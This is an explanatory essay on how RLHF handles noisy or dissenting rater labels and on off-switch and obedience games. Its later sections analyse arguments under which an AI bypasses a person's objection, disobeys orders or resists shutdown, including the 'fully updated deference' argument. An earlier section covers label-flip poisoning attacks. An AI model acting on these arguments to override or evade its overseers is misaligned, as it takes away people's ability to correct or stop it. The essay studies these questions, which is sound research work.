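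Some reward models can also preserve disagreement between groups of raters without knowing who is in which group. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score for each answer with a probability for each possible rating. If some raters love an answer and others find it harmful, the distribution can have two peaks, whereas an ordinary reward model would give only a score somewhere in between. Someone still has to decide what to do about the disagreement.

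### Assuming a rate of mistakes

Most preference datasets don't have enough labels per item to estimate each rater's reliability, so some methods simply assume an overall rate of mistakes. One of these modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$, below one half, of being the reverse of the rater's true preference. Their loss is

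$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label as given})-\varepsilon\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If the mistakes are random and $\varepsilon$ is right, the subtraction makes the expected loss the same as if no labels had been reversed. Models trained this way did better than those trained with ordinary DPO in experiments with artificially reversed labels, on film reviews and on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements.

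Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers, and 80 prefer the first while 20 prefer the second. A model that fits these labels perfectly under ordinary DPO will predict 20 percent dissent. Under the robust loss with $\varepsilon$ set at 0.2, it will predict none, because the formula assumes a 20 percent error rate, which accounts for all 20 dissenters. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between the two answers, as if the raters were unanimous. If 30 raters had dissented, the robust loss would have led to a prediction of 17 percent true dissent.

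Conservative DPO, an older variant, assumes the same error rate but adds the reversed label where the robust version subtracts it. From the same labels, a developer can therefore reduce dissent from 20 percent to zero with the robust version or raise it to 32 percent with the conservative one. The robust version is right if the 20 dissenters pressed the wrong button, but if they noticed a harm that the other 80 people missed, it discards their report.

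Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that they know the flip rate. In practice they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on data held back from training. If the held-back labels come from the same raters, cross-validation can't reveal a mistake that most of those raters share.

### Removing the labels that fit worst

How high is the real rate of mistakes? According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. Pan and colleagues estimated it for five public datasets and got a much wider range:

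| Dataset | Who labelled it | Share of labels flagged as suspect |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues produced the last two rows with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels which conflict with the predictions of a model trained on other parts of the same data. It flagged nearly half of the judgements, but nobody went back to the raters or asked experts to check whether those labels were wrong. The tool can't distinguish between labels that are hard to predict because the rater was careless, because raters wanted different things, or because the model failed to capture what the rater had seen.

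The form of the data may also account for part of the difference. Pan and colleagues score answers one at a time, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset records which of two answers a rater preferred. A decent answer that lost to an excellent one could look mislabelled when scored alone.

Pan and colleagues' own method, SelectiveRM, drops suspect labels during training. It represents each answer as a point in space, with answers of similar meaning close together. It then matches labels to the model's predictions, and the penalty for a match is larger when the answers differ in meaning or when the label and the prediction disagree. The method matches only a fixed share of the data, so the labels that would incur the largest penalties have no effect on training. They set that share to one minus the estimated rate of noise. On HH-RLHF, the same rule would discard 39 percent of the labels.

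SelectiveRM beat all the methods in the comparison. But the comparison used the three datasets with the lowest estimated noise, and the researchers had added the errors themselves by flipping labels. The experiments show that the method can find artificial errors in such data, but not how it treats a rater who is right when the neighbouring labels are wrong.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes correct labels agree with the labels of similar answers more than wrong labels do. Reports of harm can violate this assumption. "Take 5 milligrams" and "take 50 milligrams" are nearly identical, but one may recommend an overdose. A rater who rejects only the overdose gives opposite labels to two similar answers, which is the pattern the filter is designed to detect.

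The case for filtering is stronger when someone is attacking the data. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who reverses a limited number of labels to steer a model towards behaviour the attacker wants. One of their defences removes the $K$ pairs with the most influence on training, and another reduces the weight of such pairs gradually. Their guarantees cover any attack that flips at most $K$ labels, and they count the harm that the attack still does separately from the distortion that the defence introduces. The distortion matters because honest labels can also be influential. If only one rater in a dataset knows about a drug interaction, that rater's labels may be among the pairs that the defence removes.

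### Letting the model overrule its supervisor

The filters above compare a label with other labels or with the predictions of a model trained on them. Another approach relies on what a capable model has already learned. In 2023, OpenAI researchers studied how a strong model could learn from a weaker supervisor, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that outperform them. A small model acted as the supervisor and labelled the training data, making some mistakes, and a much larger model learned from those labels.

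They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered. Zero means it did no better than its supervisor, and 100 percent means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, ordinary training recovered a median of about 25 percent of the gap on a set of language tasks. Adding an "auxiliary confidence loss" raised this to nearly 80 percent.

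Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, restate how that loss works. It trains the student towards a blend of two labels:

$$\text{target}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{supervisor's label}+\alpha\times\text{student's own answer}$$

The student's answer is its current prediction rounded to yes or no, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. Suppose the student predicts that an answer is safe, and the supervisor is 90 percent sure that it is unsafe. The supervisor's label gives "safe" a probability of 0.1 and the student's rounded answer gives it 1, so the target is their average, 0.55. This lowers the student's confidence but still trains it towards "safe". Even a completely certain supervisor can only lower the target to 0.5, so an objection to a single item can't by itself reverse the student's answer.

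This is a good rule if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor, as it was in that pairing. The loss helped mainly by making the student copy fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. When the student was not much more capable than its supervisor, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. These tasks also had known correct answers. Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT's answers is much closer to taking objections from users, and on that task ordinary training recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

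Lang and colleagues found a case in which the confidence loss reduced accuracy. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supervise a student model with 14 billion parameters on yes-or-no reading questions. The supervisor was right 64.9 percent of the time. Ordinary training brought the student to 65.9 percent. With the confidence loss, the student departed from the supervisor's labels and reached only 62.2 percent, which was worse than the supervisor.

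Their alternative lets the student overrule the supervisor only on questions the student probably knows the answer to. They first train the student to predict whether it will get a question right, using other datasets with known answers. When the predicted chance is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it keeps the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With this method, the student scored 68.6 percent on the reading questions and also did better on the two other tests.

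The student is trusted here because it has been right on questions with an answer key, whereas the four raters in the nurse example were trusted because they agreed with one another. That is an improvement, but once a question is above the threshold, nothing the supervisor says about it affects the label. There is also no answer key for whether an answer humiliated someone, so a developer would have to hope that confidence learned on science quizzes carries over to such questions.

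### Raters in distress

None of these methods requires an explanation of why a rater went wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose one in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Many people who label data for AI companies work under strain, with low pay, heavy workloads, and repeated exposure to violent or abusive material. The paper suggests that these conditions may change which answers raters prefer, and that the change could end up in the models.

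They offer this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it that they have not yet carried out. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. There is much less about people who compare a model's answers, and nobody has shown that distress changed their labels.

In their hypothetical example, 20 percent of labels come from people in distress, and distress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer. This raises the overall preference for that kind of answer by 3 percentage points, say from 50 to 53 percent. Collecting more labels doesn't remove the shift, because distress always pushes the preference in the same direction. The reward model would then score that kind of answer about 0.12 points higher than the alternative.

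Training a language model on those rewards multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Raters who work for the same company under the same conditions may also resemble one another. If a thousand raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between raters in a group is 0.1, they provide only as much independent information as 48 unrelated people. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure, though not larger. It also violates Dawid and Skene's assumption that raters are independent, so if most raters in a pool are in distress, their method rates the calm one as unreliable.

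Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that distressed raters will favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, offer unconditional validation and stay with the emotion for a long time before suggesting anything practical. They expect this preference to grow with exposure to disturbing material. They also expect models trained on such labels to show the preference most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness and hardly at all on factual questions. They expect these models to lean towards supportive conversation rather than formulaic refusals when a user hints at suicide.

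The proposed audit would give each model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases. A pilot would compare three stages in the training of one open model to test whether the measurements are reliable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the pilot can't show whether distress caused anything. They say that to show this, researchers would need records of individual raters over time, or controlled experiments that compare ratings under neutral and stressful conditions.

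Even a perfect experiment of that kind could show only that distress changes labels, and a changed label may be more accurate than the original. The prediction about users who hint at suicide is an example. A rater worn down by months of disturbing conversations might prefer the warmer answer because it soothes the rater, or because the rater has learned from those conversations that a stock refusal can leave a frightened person feeling abandoned. The rater's choice and history of exposure would be the same in either case.

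Distress can make a rater catch more harmful answers and also flag more harmless ones by mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rater reviews 1,000 answers, of which 50 are harmful. When rested, she flags 30 of the harmful answers and 20 of the harmless ones. After a month of reviewing abusive material, she flags 45 of the harmful answers and 55 of the harmless ones. Her overall accuracy falls from 96 to 94 percent, so a method that scores each rater with a single number gives her ratings less weight, even though she now misses only 5 harmful answers instead of 20. Dawid and Skene's full model estimates separate error rates for harmful and harmless answers, so it would show both changes, unless its estimates of which answers are harmful came mostly from raters who miss them.

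The distress may also come from the answers themselves, just as the badly timed tablet could itself make the man confused. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether labels still drift after controlling for the prompt's topic. This is a sensible check for their hypothesis, but harmful answers are probably more common on the topics that upset raters. We would therefore expect dissent to rise with upsetting material whether raters' judgement was slipping or they were reporting harm accurately.

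To tell the two apart, someone has to assess the answer separately from the rater. Clinicians who don't know which raters were distressed could judge the disputed answers. Raters could also give reasons, which a reviewer can check without knowing anything about the raters' state. Ivey and colleagues mention an earlier project that separated mistakes from valid disagreement by collecting and evaluating raters' explanations. If the nurse had written "these two drugs together can cause bleeding" instead of only clicking, a pharmacist could have confirmed it in a minute.

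The usual test data would not be enough to reveal the bias. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, developers commonly evaluate a reward model by how well it predicts held-back labels, and if those labels come from the same distressed raters, a biased model will appear accurate. The same problem arises when calm raters share a blind spot.

A company that suspects its raters are in distress can also try to reduce it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that fair pay, psychological support and limits on exposure are owed to the workers and may also make labels more reliable. Kraus and Kroll recommend short tasks to reduce fatigue. Unlike giving distressed raters less weight, these measures don't require the company to decide in advance whose dissent is a mistake.

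## When deferring to a fallible person stops being worthwhile

Lang and colleagues chose the level of confidence at which their student model could overrule its supervisor. A machine whose only goal is to benefit a person can calculate such a level for itself by comparing the expected benefit of letting the person decide with that of going ahead. The result depends on its uncertainty about the action and its estimate of how often the person will be wrong.

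### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this choice in a very small assistance game. A machine is considering one action, which is worth some amount $U$ to a person. $U$ may be negative. The person knows what it is, and the machine has only a range of guesses. The machine moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person. The outcome is worth $U$.
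- It can switch itself off. The outcome is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows the action, which is worth $U$, or presses the off switch, which is worth 0.

The machine is there to benefit the person, so both receive the same payoff.

Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the game, gives an example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). An assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. It doesn't know how much she would like the hotel, and it considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first and Alice always answers correctly, she will approve 60 percent of the time, and the bookings she approves will be worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The extra 8 comes from the 40 percent of cases in which she refuses and avoids an average loss of 20.

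Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person's decision is never worse than acting or switching off, because she will allow a good action and stop a bad one. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of $U$, however probable it is that the action is good.

Waiting helps Rob only because the person's decision depends on $U$. If lightning pressed the switch half the time regardless of the action's value, waiting would bring Rob 5 instead of 10. A machine that treats a person's objections as random events has no reason to wait for them.

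### How much error a machine can tolerate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They argue that it would be irresponsible to give a child that young "a big red off switch". There is little doubt that the car should drive safely to the school. Something may be wrong with its driving, but a toddler would be unlikely to work out what or respond sensibly. They add that the argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

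A self-driving car that doesn't let a toddler switch it off can still call a parent if the child starts screaming. Screaming may be good evidence that something is wrong, even when the child is a poor judge of whether the car should stop.

To cover cases between the toddler and the perfectly rational person, they use a noisily rational person, who allows the action with probability

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

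The person almost never makes a mistake when β is close to zero. As β becomes very large, the person presses the switch about half the time, whatever the action is worth.

Suppose the machine's beliefs about $U$ form a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\Delta$ be the incentive to defer, meaning the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the other two options. Their second theorem is

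$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

The first term is what the machine gains because the person's decisions respond to the action's value, $U$. In it, the variance $\sigma^2$ measures how unsure the machine is about $U$, and the expectation is the person's average responsiveness, or how much the chance of allowing the action rises with each extra unit of $U$. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if the person's overruling were unrelated to the action's value. Here $|\mu|$ is how much the machine expects to gain or lose by acting, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the person will overrule its best guess, which means pressing the switch if the machine expects the action to be good.

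Rob's beliefs about the hotel are close to $\mu=10$ and $\sigma=30$. With these values and a rational person, the first term is 11.3 and the second is 3.7, so deferring gains 7.6. With a person who presses the switch at random, the first term is zero and the second is 5, so deferring loses 5.

For a noisily rational person, the break-even point has a simple form. Deferring beats the alternatives exactly when

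$$\beta<\frac{\sigma^2}{2|\mu|}$$

At the break-even point, the actions that the person would block are worth zero on average. The machine estimates that good actions are more common than bad ones, but the person blocks good ones less often. These effects cancel, so blocked actions worth 20 are exactly as common as blocked actions worth −20, and the same holds for every other pair of opposite values.

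In the example, the limit on β is 45. A person at that limit is quite unreliable and would block an action worth 30 about a third of the time. But if $\sigma$ falls from 30 to 10 while $\mu$ stays at 10, the limit falls to 5, so a machine with a third of the uncertainty tolerates only a ninth as much error.

A designer could keep the machine deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but the machine would then be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a machine will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. In their simulations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what a correct Bayesian calculation would give. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the machine had more actions to choose from.

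### Alice makes mistakes

Russell's example has no mistakes in it, and the following figures, which add them, are not his. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer at a rate $e$, whether the hotel would be good or bad for her. Asking her is then worth

$$0.6\times30\times(1-e)-0.4\times20\times e=18-26e$$

Booking without asking is still worth 10, so asking is worse than not asking once the person's error rate $e$ exceeds 8/26, or about 31 percent, and few people are wrong about hotels that often.

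But suppose Rob has learned that the hotel can't be worse for Alice than −10, and considers every value from −10 to 60 equally likely. Booking is now worth 25, and asking an Alice who never errs is worth 25.7. The break-even error rate falls to 2.7 percent, even though Alice is as reliable as before, because Rob has ruled out the outcomes that her refusal was most useful for avoiding.

Her two kinds of mistake don't count equally. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell curve and allow any belief and any pattern of error. They show that only five numbers matter: how likely the action is to be good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how often the person decides correctly in each case. In the first version of the hotel example, good bookings contribute 18 to Rob's expectations and bad ones subtract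 8. If Alice refuses a share $f$ of good bookings and approves a share $m$ of bad ones, asking is better than booking outright when

$$8(1-m)>18f$$

The left side is the harm she prevents, and the right side is the benefit she blocks. If she approves every good booking, asking her is still worthwhile when she catches only one bad booking in ten. If she catches every bad booking, asking her stops being worthwhile once she refuses more than 44 percent of the good ones. Only mistaken objections can make asking her worse than not asking. An assistant that decides a person is confused and objects to everything is assuming a high $f$.

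At the break-even point, the booking is worth exactly zero on average when Alice refuses it. Beyond that point, Rob would expect to do better by booking even after she said no. So if asking takes no time or effort, a machine that doesn't ask for this reason has already decided to discount an objection.

### Overruling an objection that is probably right

In Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Rob's beliefs about the value of booking are spread evenly from −10 to 90. Booking has an expected value of 40, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice first raises it to 40.5. Asking is no longer better than booking once her error rate reaches about 1.2 percent.

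If Alice errs 2 percent of the time, Rob will book regardless of her answer. In a thousand cases she would refuse 116 times, and 98 of those refusals would be correct. But each correct refusal spares her a loss of only 5 on average, while each of the 18 mistaken ones deprives her of a gain of 45. Booking despite a refusal therefore gains her about 2.8 on average, even though 84 percent of her refusals are correct.

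So a system can discount an objection without concluding that the person is probably mistaken, as long as heeding a mistaken objection would do much more harm than ignoring a correct one. The reverse was true in the case of the man and his water tablet, where heeding a mistaken objection would have done almost no harm.

Neth considers several reasons Rob might expect misleading answers. Rob may mishear Alice, or she may be lying, bargaining or deceiving herself about what she wants. A designer could force Rob to assume that none of this happens. But an assistant with such a poor model of human psychology would do badly at many tasks that involve people, so Neth doubts anyone would use it for important work.

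In the original game, deferring seems valuable because learning is valuable, and a theorem by I. J. Good shows that free information never makes an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average. Neth points out that deferring differs from learning because a machine that defers has to obey Alice's answer, while one that learns can hear it and then choose. With a 2 percent error rate, Rob loses nothing by listening but expects to lose slightly by deferring.

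Neth also questions whether real machines would always want to learn. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that follows a decision theory giving extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid free information because the information could mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, and an agent that suspects it might update wrongly can sometimes rationally refuse to learn.

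### More rounds and costly questions

In the original game there is only one decision, and the machine loses nothing by asking. Alignment researchers have discussed a version online that lasts for 100 rounds and gives the machine two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. In the first round the machine proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to switch off. If there were no more rounds, it would comply. With 99 rounds left, it does better by dropping the bad action, staying on and proposing the other one. Letting the person also answer "wait" solves this, because the machine can then take "off" to mean that it has nothing worthwhile to offer.

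People find long plans harder to judge than single actions, so a machine that allows for this will defer less on long plans. It could make mistakes rarer by asking about one small step at a time, but each question takes up the person's attention, and a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be of little use. With the wider range of beliefs about the hotel, Rob should ask a perfectly reliable Alice only if the burden of the question is less than 8. With the range from −10 to 60, that threshold falls to about 0.7.

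Some failures to defer are more serious than others. In these longer games, machines that ignore an instruction to switch off typically pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to take the action the person has just rejected.

### A person who sees less than the machine

In the original off-switch game, the person knows exactly what the machine's action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, studies what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't. They find that a machine may do best by sometimes bypassing even a perfectly rational person.

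In their example, an assistant writes code to delete some files from a woman's computer. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether its code is of the old or the new type, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
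| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide based on the average payoff for each version. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is 2, for an expected payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the expected payoff rises to 1.75. Her answers are the same, but she no longer blocks old code on version 1.0, where it would have worked.

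So when the assistant always asks, some of her objections are mistaken even though her reasoning is sound. A system that attributes them to bias or confusion has misunderstood her, because she lacks information that the system has. In this game, the natural remedy is to tell her which type of code it is. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, there is a best policy in which it always defers.

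Partial remedies can make matters worse by leading the assistant to defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the woman can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, the assistant starts running one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Her better information lets them divide the decisions differently, with the assistant handling some cases alone. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can also reduce how much it defers.

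These policies have the highest expected payoff, so it isn't obvious that bypassing the woman is bad. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoffs in such a model may not include everything she wants. For example, she might care about being asked before code runs on her computer. They also leave open how often cases like theirs arise in practice.

A person who knows less than the machine can also object too little. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that plans to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which would make the grab worth −840. Its supervisor can't see this. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent and values a safe grab at 430, so she expects the grab to be worth 49 and would approve it if the robot asked. The robot expects her to approve,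 so it doesn't ask, and the load falls. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would take the question as a warning and stop the grab.

### Learning from a person's choices

The original game doesn't specify how the machine formed its beliefs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the person sends the machine a set of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The machine estimates the person's tastes from these choices, allowing for random mistakes, and then acts, does nothing or defers. They prove that if the person is fallible, deferring is never the best option for a machine that is certain of the person's tastes. If sending messages carries a penalty, such a machine won't defer even to a perfectly rational person.

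In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices by a person, machines that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, even when they calculated it only approximately. A machine that reduced the same choices to a single best estimate of the person's tastes, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. It couldn't represent the possibility that it was wrong, so it could only lose by letting a fallible person decide.

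People can also look more fallible than they are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone who has to choose between two options she can't compare, as a rater often does when the software offers no way to say "neither". She may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. They prove that a machine that assumes she always has a preference will treat this reversal as random error. After enough of these forced choices, the machine raises its estimate of her β and becomes less likely to defer to her on questions where she does have a clear view.

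### When the machine has nothing left to learn

Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer, and learning reduces uncertainty. Suppose the machine with $\mu=10$ and $\sigma=30$ makes eight independent observations, each with a noise standard deviation of 30, and its mean stays at 10. Its standard deviation falls to 10, and the largest β at which it still defers falls from 45 to 5. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, so does the first term in the theorem, and the machine will defer only to a person who never errs.

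Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* extends this into a general argument against relying on uncertainty to keep a machine correctable. It can be set out in six steps:

1. The machine's goal is whatever people really want, and at first it is unsure what that is.
2. People know more about this than the machine does, so an objection from them is evidence about the goal.
3. Their other behaviour is evidence too, so the machine can learn by watching and questioning them while it stays on.
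4. The machine expects to serve its goal better by staying on, learning all it can and then acting than by letting people switch it off now.
5. Once it has learned all that it expects to learn from people, a further objection carries no news. The machine averages over whatever uncertainty is left and behaves as though its goal had been fixed all along.
6. A capable machine can foresee this, so it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

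Suppose an AI system thinks three theories of what people want are equally likely, and no outcome would satisfy more than one of them. It starts acting on the first theory, then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch and concludes that the theory is wrong. If it guesses between the other two, it has a 50 percent chance of doing what people want. If people left to themselves would achieve, say, 70 percent of what is possible, letting them switch it off is better than guessing. But it might achieve nearly 100 percent if it kept them from the switch and asked a few more questions before acting.

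The fourth step is weaker than the others. Resisting shutdown may do harm, and a machine that values what people want should count that harm. The argument works only if the expected benefit of staying on outweighs it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the basic problem, though. In their game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about the action. They write that if the machine had other sources, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

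A designer might try to block the third step by making the machine believe that it can't learn what people want by watching them. Arbital argues that this would undermine the second step, because the machine would also learn nothing about what people want from seeing them reach for the switch.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) calls an agent "settled" if it sees nothing to learn from being overruled, either about its goal or about its own competence. To such an agent, people's power to overrule it is only a risk to its plans, even if its goal is human welfare. A correct welfare goal would stop it from killing the people it serves, but not from making sure they never use their veto.

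### Whether the machine would then be right

A machine that has learned everything about what people want may have no reason to defer to them. A self-driving car is right not to defer to a toddler, and a machine with accurate beliefs does better on average, by its own measure of what people want, when it ignores objections that those beliefs imply it should ignore.

Russell took roughly this position in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports their arguments. Russell wrote that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given it a starting belief, or prior, that ruled out the true one, which a sensible prior doesn't do. Even if the machine ended up with a goal 0.1 percent off, people would still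 get at least 99.9 percent of what they wanted, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He also pointed out that staying on to observe is itself an action, which might use scarce resources or block a railway line. Unless the machine was sure this was harmless, it would have a reason to ask.

Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops investigating before it is certain, once it expects further evidence to be worth less than the resources needed to get it. Its best estimate may still be badly wrong at that point. He thinks this would happen with any rule for learning human values that anyone currently knows how to write down. If someone did find a rule that worked, the machine would be safe because its goal was right, but it would still not let people edit the rule.

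The blog's author, Scott Alexander, declined to take a side. He thought the disagreement came down to whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of what people want that people couldn't correct. Yudkowsky's replies would make sense if it could, and Russell's if it couldn't.

Neth's analysis supports the worry about priors without assuming a superintelligent machine. The off-switch game appealed to researchers because designers wouldn't have to specify the right goal in advance. But once people can send misleading signals, whether the machine defers depends on its prior, which is presumably just as hard to specify. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A machine that was confident enough in the plan, and slightly unsure whether it would understand our answer, would go ahead without asking. Some researchers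 therefore want shutdown instructions to take priority over every other goal, so that compliance doesn't depend on what the machine believes.

The hotel example shows how much harm a wrong prior can do. Suppose Alice errs 10 percent of the time and Rob knows it. The value of hotels to her ranges from −40 to 60, but Rob believes it ranges from −10 to 60. Rob calculates that booking is worth 25 and asking is worth about 23, so it books without asking. In fact, booking is worth 10 and asking is worth 15.4, so Rob loses an average of 5.4 per booking. If Rob made the opposite mistake, believing in the wider range when the narrower one was true, it would ask unnecessarily and lose an average of 1.9 each time. In this example, the loss from overconfidence is nearly three times as large.

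Rob may not discover its mistake from Alice's complaints. Suppose she keeps telling it which bookings she objects to, with the same error rate as before. Rob expects her to object to 21 bookings in a hundred, but she objects to 42. It could conclude that it is worse at choosing hotels than it thought. However, Milli and colleagues and, separately, Carey have shown that deference can also fail when the machine's model of the person is wrong, so Rob could revise its model of Alice instead. If it keeps its beliefs about the hotels and raises its estimate of her error rate from 10 to 39 percent, it will predict 42 objections in a hundred.

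## How a wrong model of the person hides real preferences

When Alice objects to Rob's bookings, Rob may blame either the bookings or her judgement, depending partly on which preferences its model of her includes. If the model leaves out something she cares about, her orders about that thing look like mistakes to Rob.

### A robot that infers what its orders are for

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a robot one order per round, which the robot can choose whether to obey. Each action's value to the person is a weighted sum of its several features. The person, who is noisily rational, knows the weights, written θ, but the robot doesn't. Unlike the machine in the off-switch game, this robot has to learn what the person wants from the orders.

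A blindly obedient robot does whatever the person says. An inferring robot uses all the orders so far to estimate the weights, then takes the action that scores best, even if the person just ordered a different one. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot is an inferring one that acts on its average estimate of the weights, and that on average it never does worse than a blindly obedient one. It can always obey, so it disobeys only when it expects a better result. The two robots behave identically if the person is fully rational, because every order is already the best action, but the inferring robot does better if the person sometimes makes mistakes.

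The simulations used ten actions and ten features, with β set at 2 and the weights and features drawn at random. The robot used maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made the orders so far most probable and ignoring any prior beliefs. It earned more than an obedient robot, and it obeyed less and less as it learned. In the long run such a robot follows an order only if the order is the best one available, so if a person gives the best order 60 percent of the time, the robot obeys 60 percent of the time. The robot eventually gains most from disobeying the least rational people, but it learns more slowly from them because their orders are noisier.

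If the robot's model of the person is right, most of us would want it to use that model to reinterpret what the person says. A man who says "nine" when he means "eight" is better off with an assistant that notices the mistake.

### What the model leaves out

Milli and colleagues also gave the robot the wrong set of features. When it lacked some that the person cared about, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. When it had extra features that the person didn't care about, it obeyed more than one with the correct model, but it still eventually reached the maximum gain because it learned that the extra features had no weight.

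The man with the water tablet shows how a missing feature causes harm. Suppose he gives his assistant twenty orders. In twelve, he picks the option that helps him take more of his doses, such as a louder reminder, and nothing else is at stake. In the other eight, he tells the assistant to move the tablet back from nine at night to eight in the morning. He misses more doses that way, but he sleeps through the night. He cares about both his doses and his sleep, and all twenty orders are exactly what he wants.

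The assistant's model of the man has one feature, doses taken. He has chosen more doses twelve times and fewer doses eight times. The best-fitting weight is positive but small, and it predicts that he will choose more doses 60 percent of the time. So the assistant concludes that he wants his doses but chooses wrongly two times in five. It keeps the tablet at nine and counts all eight of his orders about it as slips. If the model had a second feature for undisturbed nights, his choices would look perfectly consistent.

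Including an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the tablet, would do much less harm. The assistant might briefly suppose that he dislikes white tablets in the evening, but that would at least give it a reason to do as he says until other orders showed that colour doesn't matter to him. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

A maximum-likelihood robot takes the same actions whatever value of β it assumes, because the probability of an order depends only on the ratio of the weights to β. If the robot doubles β, the best-fitting weights double too, and the ranking of the actions stays the same. A wrong β can change the actions of the Bayes-optimal robot, because it weighs the orders against a prior, and a higher β makes each order weaker evidence.

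Suppose the assistant is 95 percent sure that the man is better off with the tablet at nine, by 2 points. The only other possibility it considers is that he is better off with it at eight, also by 2 points. He keeps ordering eight o'clock. If the assistant assumes that β is 1, it needs two orders to conclude that eight is probably better. It needs six if it assumes that β is 4, and thirty if it assumes 20. A maximum-likelihood assistant uses no prior, so it would switch after the first order in all three cases.

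The robot that is optimal when its model is right can be the more fragile one when the model is wrong. Milli and colleagues also prove that if any robot that infers preferences would follow a noisily rational person's first order, the maximum-likelihood robot would too. They see this as giving people the benefit of the doubt, and use it to build a test that starts with a period of obedience and checks whether the robot's model is missing features.

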